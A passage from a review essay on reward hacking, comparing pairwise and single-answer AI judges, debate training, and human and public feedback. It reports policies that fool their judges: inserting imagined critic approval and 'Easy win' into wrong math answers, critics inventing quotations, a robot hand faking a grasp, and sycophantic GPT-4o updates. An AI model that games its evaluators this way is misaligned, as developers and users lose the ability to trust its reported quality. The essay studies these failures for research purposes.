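Two other systems change more than the ranking. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator to show rare driving events, such as a car spinning or rolling over. The generator produced 16 videos of each event, and a pairwise model compared the vehicles in them. A vehicle got credit for a win only if the model was at least 85% confident. This addresses near ties more directly than ranking does, because vehicles that the model can't tell apart get no credit.

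The pairwise model predicted 95% of held-out preferences, compared with 91% for a scoring model built on the same image network, so seeing both images at once reduced fit error. Zhang, Fan and colleagues then trained generators on each kind of reward for 200 steps. Training on scores helped less and sometimes produced artifacts, which they attribute to reward hacking, but their evidence is again a selection of images. They also plotted steady improvement during training on pairwise rewards, but they measured it with the same model that supplied the rewards, so the curve would have risen even if the generator had been exploiting that model.

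*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. A pairwise reward model estimates the probability that the new answer is better, averaged over both orders of the two answers, and PPO uses this average as the reward.

A win probability flattens out as the answer improves. If an answer starts level with the reference, a one-point gain in its Bradley–Terry score raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%. If it is already four points ahead, the same gain raises its chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Xu and colleagues argue that this reduces the incentive to improve further on prompts where the policy already does well. The flattening comes from the logistic function, so an ordinary reward model can have it too if developers convert the score gap to a probability. Small gains stay small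 under PPO because, unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation.

On ByteDance's internal tests, a 70-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 52.3 overall, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO. It scored three points higher on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 1.5 points lower on a coding benchmark. Xu and colleagues credit the improvement in reasoning to less reward hacking, and say the policy could move far from its starting point without reward hacking. They did not plot true quality against KL divergence to demonstrate this.

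Xu and colleagues also found a small case of overoptimization in the choice of reference. They chose each reference by best-of-n sampling, using an ordinary reward model to score responses from the starting model. In tests on a smaller policy, final performance improved up to n = 30, then fell from 41.7 to 41.2 at n = 50. They suggest that the highest scores had become unreliable. Although the policy never trained on those scores, errors in them still affected it through the reference.

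### A test with known answers

Researchers at Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about comparisons in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge. The researchers measured accuracy against known answers, which they kept out of the rewards.

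In the baseline, the judge read one solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of "correct" votes. The reward rose throughout training, but accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The policy had learned to sway the judge by inserting passages that imitated the judge or an approving critic. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. One problem describes a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive during the day, the eighth has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy answered 128 because it assumed that the ninth letter was always typed next. The correct answer is 704, because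 the ninth letter may already have been typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The solution then included imaginary approval from a critic and the comment "Easy win", and the judge accepted it.

The researchers hoped such tricks would work less often if the judge saw a correct solution next to an incorrect one. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. With the same total number of judgments as the baseline, the policy hacked the judge faster than the baseline did. Comparisons trained the policy toward the judge's preferences more efficiently, but those preferences depended partly on things other than correctness.

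The test was preliminary. The researchers held out no problems for validation and did not study in detail what the policy had learned to do. The test is still direct evidence on the question, because they gave the same judge both tasks and checked the results against known answers.

### Adding an opponent

The paper's main experiment kept the single verdicts but had a critic argue against each solution before the judge decided. The same model played both roles. If six of the judge's eight votes favored the solution, its author received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

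Debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on held-out problems, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the true answers. It closed about 45% of the gap between the two. The methods differed more after the peak, when the baseline's accuracy declined with further training but debate's stayed near its highest level. The judge also remained accurate for much longer under debate. Developers without known answers would have no obvious way to tell when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than the two-point gain suggests.

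These results warrant caution because the comparison pools three baseline runs and four debate runs with different settings. Debate also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Slower learning could explain some of the delay in hacking, although it doesn't readily explain the higher peak.

Debate also needed limits on the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without them, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, exploited the judge's bias toward length and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Telling the critic to be honest and admit when a solution was correct had no lasting effect, because its reward depended on winning. The researchers think debate training will normally lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

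Hacking happened faster when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. When the solver could reply to the critic, accuracy returned almost to the level of debate with the normal judge.

Debate and pairwise comparison both give the judge a second text to read. In debate, a critic writes that text and gains by pointing out an error in the solution. In pairwise comparison, the text is another solution, which only has to look better and comes from a policy that may have learned the same way of fooling the judge. This difference probably explains part of why debate helped and comparison did not, though the researchers did not test it.

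### Why the findings might conflict

Nobody has run an experiment that would settle the disagreement, so what follows is inference. The mathematics task itself may make comparisons less useful. A comparison carries information about correctness only if exactly one of the two solutions is correct. If the policy solves a problem with a certain probability and its attempts are independent, the pairs divide as follows:

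| Chance of solving the problem | Exactly one correct | Both correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 1% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 42% | 49% | 9% |
| 90% | 18% | 81% | 1% |

In at least half of the pairs, then, even a judge that has the right answer must choose on some basis other than correctness. One solution gets the full reward even when both are wrong, and the other gets nothing even when both are correct. If the judge tends to settle these cases by confidence or polish, the policy learns to write confidently, which also helps its wrong solutions against correct ones. Two travel plans or two images, by contrast, almost always differ somewhat in quality, so a forced choice can still reward a real difference.

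A judge that evaluates each solution separately can reject both solutions in a pair if both are wrong. GRPO's normalization could partly undo this benefit. If seven wrong solutions get no favorable votes and an eighth gets one out of eight, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65. DeepMind doesn't describe the reinforcement learning algorithm it used, so it isn't clear whether this happened in its baseline. But if none of the wrong solutions gets a favorable vote, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, whereas a forced comparison always has a winner.

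Pairwise comparison also replaced a different kind of judgment in each experiment. Wang and colleagues replaced graded scores, which bunch together and have no natural meaning, while DeepMind replaced a yes-or-no verdict on a factual question. "Is this answer correct?" is a much clearer question than "How good is this picture from 0 to 1?", so comparison may have had less to improve in DeepMind's experiment.

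Another possible explanation is the strength of the judge relative to the policy. Qwen3-Max is far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter models it judged in the ArenaRL experiments, whereas DeepMind deliberately chose a judge that the policy would overtake. The mathematics policy also addressed its judge in nearly every solution by late in training, which an image generator can't do in words. A strong judge may see a real difference when it compares two answers, while a weaker one may only be choosing between two persuasive texts. DeepMind did not repeat the pairwise test with a stronger judge, so this explanation remains a guess.

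The way each paper measured success may matter most:

| Paper | Task | Main evidence about hacking |
|---|---|---|
| *Pref-GRPO* | Images | Drift visible in samples |
| *ArenaRL* | Travel, research and writing | None direct; win rates from AI judges |
| *ReinDriveGen* | Driving videos | Artifacts visible in samples |
| *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* | General language tasks | None direct; benchmark scores |
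| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Mathematics | Judge's verdicts checked against known answers |

DeepMind found that comparisons moved the policy toward the judge's preferences more efficiently. That would have looked like a success if measured by the same judge's win rates. Only checking against the known answers revealed that the policy was getting better at persuading the judge instead of solving the problems. The positive results for travel planning rest partly on the same kind of win rates, so they could reflect better plans, more persuasive plans or both. The agreement with human evaluators makes it unlikely that persuasion explains everything.

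The findings are therefore compatible. Comparing answers can reduce noise and fit error, and ranking can reduce the influence of extreme scores. Both effects help the policy improve where the judge is right, but a less noisy signal can also lead the policy to the judge's consistent mistakes sooner.

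## When the judge itself is wrong

Premise 4 is that the judge remains accurate on the answers that optimization produces. Several experiments from 2026 test this with AI judges that evaluate the policy's answers throughout training. Most of these experiments used no reward model fitted to the judgments, so a policy that earns undeserved approval in them must be exploiting the judge's own errors.

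Most of these judges evaluate one answer at a time instead of comparing two. The results test premise 4, but they can't show whether pairwise judgments are easier or harder to exploit than judgments of single answers.

### Training on a model's own approval

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained language models on grade-school math problems using the models' own verdicts. In each round, a model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the solution. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Zhou measured accuracy by comparing answers with the known solutions, but did not use the results in training.

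When Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, was used in both roles, the outcome varied from run to run. In three of five runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, with no significant change in accuracy. The judge accepted 54% of wrong answers before training and 75% to 82% afterwards. The other two runs showed no such rise, so the same model and settings don't always lead to judge hacking.

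To check whether only Gemma would miss these errors, Zhou had a different model, Qwen3-4B, judge the answers from three of the runs. Qwen3-4B accepted 35% of the wrong answers produced before training, compared with 62% and 64% of those produced after the two runs with hacking. After the run without hacking, the rate was about the same as before training.

Qwen3-4B did worse when it judged itself. Zhou had it answer without its usual reasoning, to keep its accuracy low. Over three runs, its average pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Other judges also accepted more of its wrong answers after training (these figures come from one run):

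| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Requiring three judges to agree gave only partial protection, and less once their agreement became the training target. When Zhou rewarded unanimous approval, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

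How large that gap can get depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is the policy's accuracy, and the judge accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

pass rate = a·t + (1 − a)·f

The pass rate can therefore exceed accuracy a by at most 1 − a. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and Qwen3-4B came within 7 points of it. When Zhou let the Qwen3 models reason first, their accuracy was 76% to 88% and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The largest gaps thus come from easy problems that a model had to answer without reasoning first. But developers most need a judge for tasks that their models often get wrong, and the limit is high for those tasks.

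The judges accept the wrong answers when queried, so these errors come from the judges rather than from DPO's implicit reward. Earlier experiments showed that the implicit reward can also cause problems.

### How fast and how far hacking goes

In DeepMind's experiments with debate, policies hacked a weakened judge faster. That could be because the judge was worse, or because the policy's advantage over it was larger. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate these explanations by using GRPO to train policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the same kind of mathematics problems, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The reward was the judge's rescaled confidence that an answer was correct.

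In none of the 12 combinations did average accuracy on held-out problems rise by more than 4 points at any stage. The smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy, changed as follows over 150 training steps:

| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62%, 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68%, 100% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 60%, 91% | 11% |
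| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 59%, 94% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57%, 91% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 60%, 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47%, 58% | 33% |

Training on the true answers instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward explains that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy's gain from true answers was too small to distinguish from chance, and it may have had little to learn from such short training. But its accuracy didn't collapse, so the judges' rewards caused the steep falls in the table.

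The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted one in which every step is right except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31.

Wang measured how much a policy fooled its judge as the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, divided by the largest possible rise. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Within a family of models, larger judges were also fooled less. Size mattered little across families, though. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the measure ended at 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2.

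The pace is harder to explain. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a bigger advantage over the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. If the gap in ability determined the pace, the first pair should have taken at least as long to reach the halfway level. It took about 26 steps, while the second pair took about 90. A second planned comparison also went against the gap explanation. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policy. Wang's results therefore can't establish what happens when a policy overtakes its judge, as in DeepMind's experiments.

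### Which errors a policy finds

A policy can learn to exploit a judge's error only if it first produces, by chance, an answer that triggers the error. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) turned this into a prediction in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* For each of 14 known kinds of empty answer, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product exposure.

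With 256 answers per training step, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step. A flaw that gets past the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers is rewarded less than once per step on average. The model should learn the first flaw sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the flaw with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right flaw in 6 of those runs, and the policy's habits alone did so in 2. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two flaws, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions, and exposure was correct in all six.

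Exposure predicts only which flaw spreads first. Once that flaw appears in most of the policy's answers, another flaw that the judge accepts even more often can replace it, if the policy still occasionally produces that second flaw. This happened in several runs.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. On these problems, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO's normalization gave it about 2.6 times the weight it had on easy problems. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers gave little indication of whether it would be exploited. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one.

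These runs show which errors spread once they are present, but not how often they arise naturally. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws by fine-tuning the policy, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, because it otherwise produced them only 19 times in about 175,000 answers. Control runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

### An experiment with pairwise judges

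Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a policy on comparisons. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality and fine-tuned smaller judges to reproduce its verdicts. These judges compared all the answers in a group, and each answer's reward was its win rate, as in Pref-GRPO. Because the judges were fitted to another model's verdicts, this set-up allows both fit error and judge error.

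One judge gave its verdict immediately and agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of test pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained on its verdicts kept improving according to that judge but got much worse according to gpt-oss-120b, which is the familiar overoptimization of a fitted model.

A second judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and matched 94.8% of the verdicts. The policy trained on this judge also scored very well when gpt-oss-120b judged it. On the hard prompts of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, it scored 86.2%, compared with 86.8% for o3, a far more capable OpenAI model. But when Liu and colleagues read its answers, they found it had learned to mislead the judge instead of writing better answers. Reducing fit error had led the policy to errors in gpt-oss-120b's own judgments, which GPT-4.1 shared.

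Single scores produced the same pattern in the main experiments, so judging in pairs didn't prevent the hacking. The pairwise test used only one policy and one judge size because it took about six times as long as training on scores.

### People as judges

Human judges can make consistent mistakes too. In work by Christiano and colleagues, people judged video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

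The robot was trained with a reward model that the researchers kept refitting to new human comparisons. The reward model apparently predicted correctly what the evaluators would approve of, so the error was in the evaluators' judgment, and the same people would have rewarded the same trick if asked directly. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

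Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured such mistakes in people evaluating language models. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but the evaluators' verdicts got worse:

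| Task and training reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 43%, 59% | 41%, 65% |
| Questions, general reward model | 41%, 48% | 47%, 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31%, 46% | up 18 points |

With two possible answers, an error rate of 59% is worse than tossing a coin.

Researchers who later examined the code blamed much of this on bugs. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but during training the policy received only the first 482, which usually didn't contain the answer. The reward models received none of the story. In reruns, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, since correct answers didn't earn it more reward. When the researchers restored the full stories and also switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy reached 72% instead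 of staying near 50%.

This rerun covered one of the three set-ups and involved no human evaluators. It also doesn't show that the missing text alone caused the hacking. When the critics cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy dropped, but the pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return.

The original team replied that many training systems shorten long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model simulated evaluators with no time to read it. The critics answered that the paper mentions neither choice and presents its set-up as standard practice. The critics have the better case on this point, because a policy that isn't given the relevant passage can learn little except how to persuade.

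Both kinds of error probably contributed to the question-answering results. A reward model without the story can't reproduce the judgments of people who have it, so fit error influenced the training. Judge error explains why people who had the story then accepted the model's answers. The human evaluations are still evidence that persuasive wrong answers fool hurried readers, but they are poor evidence of how often normal RLHF produces such answers.

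The programming task used no learned reward model. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the evaluators' own checks. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. The rise in mistaken approvals therefore seems to come mainly from judge error. But the critics estimated that about 30% of the problem descriptions were also too long for the policy's input, and they didn't rerun this task, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

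### Approval from the public

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

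A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so this is another case about premise 4, not about pairing. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. It probably fitted a model to them, because users had rated old answers and reinforcement learning requires scores for new ones.

Fit error could have added to the problem, but the events before the release suggest judge error. OpenAI tried the new version with a small number of users, without involving a reward model, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users' response was positive, a decision it later called wrong. The users may have been right about which answers they enjoyed, but OpenAI wanted the answers to be more than enjoyable.

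Public votes can also influence a developer's choices even when no model is trained on them. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to fit a Bradley–Terry score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before the release of Llama 4.

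This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models instead of answers. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of ten versions raised the published score by about 100 points, enough to beat an otherwise equal rival about 64% of the time. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site, though the work also used about 2 million recorded votes.

Selecting the version with the best score can exploit two kinds of error, fit error and judge error. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points. The best score would then be about 20 points too high by luck alone. This is fit error, and more votes on the chosen version would remove it. But if one version wins because voters like its tone, and tone isn't what the site's readers want to measure, its lead comes from judge error, and more votes would only confirm that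 lead.

The Llama 4 episode appears to involve the second kind. For the launch, Meta entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released to the public. Arena's organizers said Meta should have made this clearer and changed their rules, while Meta said that it regularly experiments with custom versions. The organizers later disputed Singh and colleagues' criticisms, arguing that a company doesn't treat others unfairly by submitting more models for testing. This argument concerns the site's fairness and leaves open whether votes reward the right qualities. Meta hasn't published how it trained the experimental version, so outsiders can't tell whether the training involved a reward model, but the final choice among versions needed only the votes.

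### Better judges

In many of these cases, the judge lacked something developers could supply, such as a reference answer, more time, better tools or a critic.

When Zhou told the judge, Qwen3-4B, to recompute each solution before judging it, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers from a hacked policy. The figure fell to 1.2% when Zhou made the judge write down its own final answer as a reference before using the policy's. A judge that works independently and requires an exact match accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false approval rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems.

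The protection also worked in training. Zhou had the judge work out its own answer without seeing the policy's, and rewarded the policy only when the two matched. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With Gemma as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the judge, it accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers. However, accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the better judge prevented hacking without making the policy more capable.

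Having the judge answer first requires a judge that can solve the problem. In a programming test, Zhou let judges pick their favorite from 16 programs, then measured how far the judges' approval rate exceeded the true success rate. Answering first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match, which an essay or a travel plan doesn't have.

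Giving a judge the reference answer doesn't always stop it from accepting bad answers. Every judge that Lyu and colleagues tested had the reference answer, yet one accepted a particular empty answer on 63% of problems. Another judge, xVerify, accepted each empty answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in any run.

Liu and colleagues trained versions of the same scoring judge that wrote about 40, 200 or 980 tokens of reasoning. Judges that reasoned for longer agreed more closely with gpt-oss-120b and produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated higher. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed hacking. Detailed grading instructions for each prompt raised agreement from 87.8 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale but didn't prevent hacking either. These changes all bring a judge closer to gpt-oss-120b, so they can't correct gpt-oss-120b's own errors.

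The evidence that more time helps human judges is indirect. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes for each story question and were wrong more than 40% of the time, even before RLHF. The answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The difference suggests that time helps, though the groups also benefited from pooling their judgments.

Tools worked well for the robot hand, where lines showing depth removed that particular illusion. In the programming task, evaluators could run tests but usually wrote only a few simple ones, while the full set averaged 34 per problem. Running the full set would have caught every program the study counted as wrong, but someone has to write those tests first. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to let concerns about behavior block a release, but it did not report how well the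 new tests work.

Critics can also help an AI judge, as the debate experiments showed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also tested a critic that was rewarded, using the true answers, for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it acted as the judge. Persuading a weaker judge was apparently harder than recognizing the right solution. Results with human judges are mixed. In earlier experiments summarized in the same paper, one- and two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Later work found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4.
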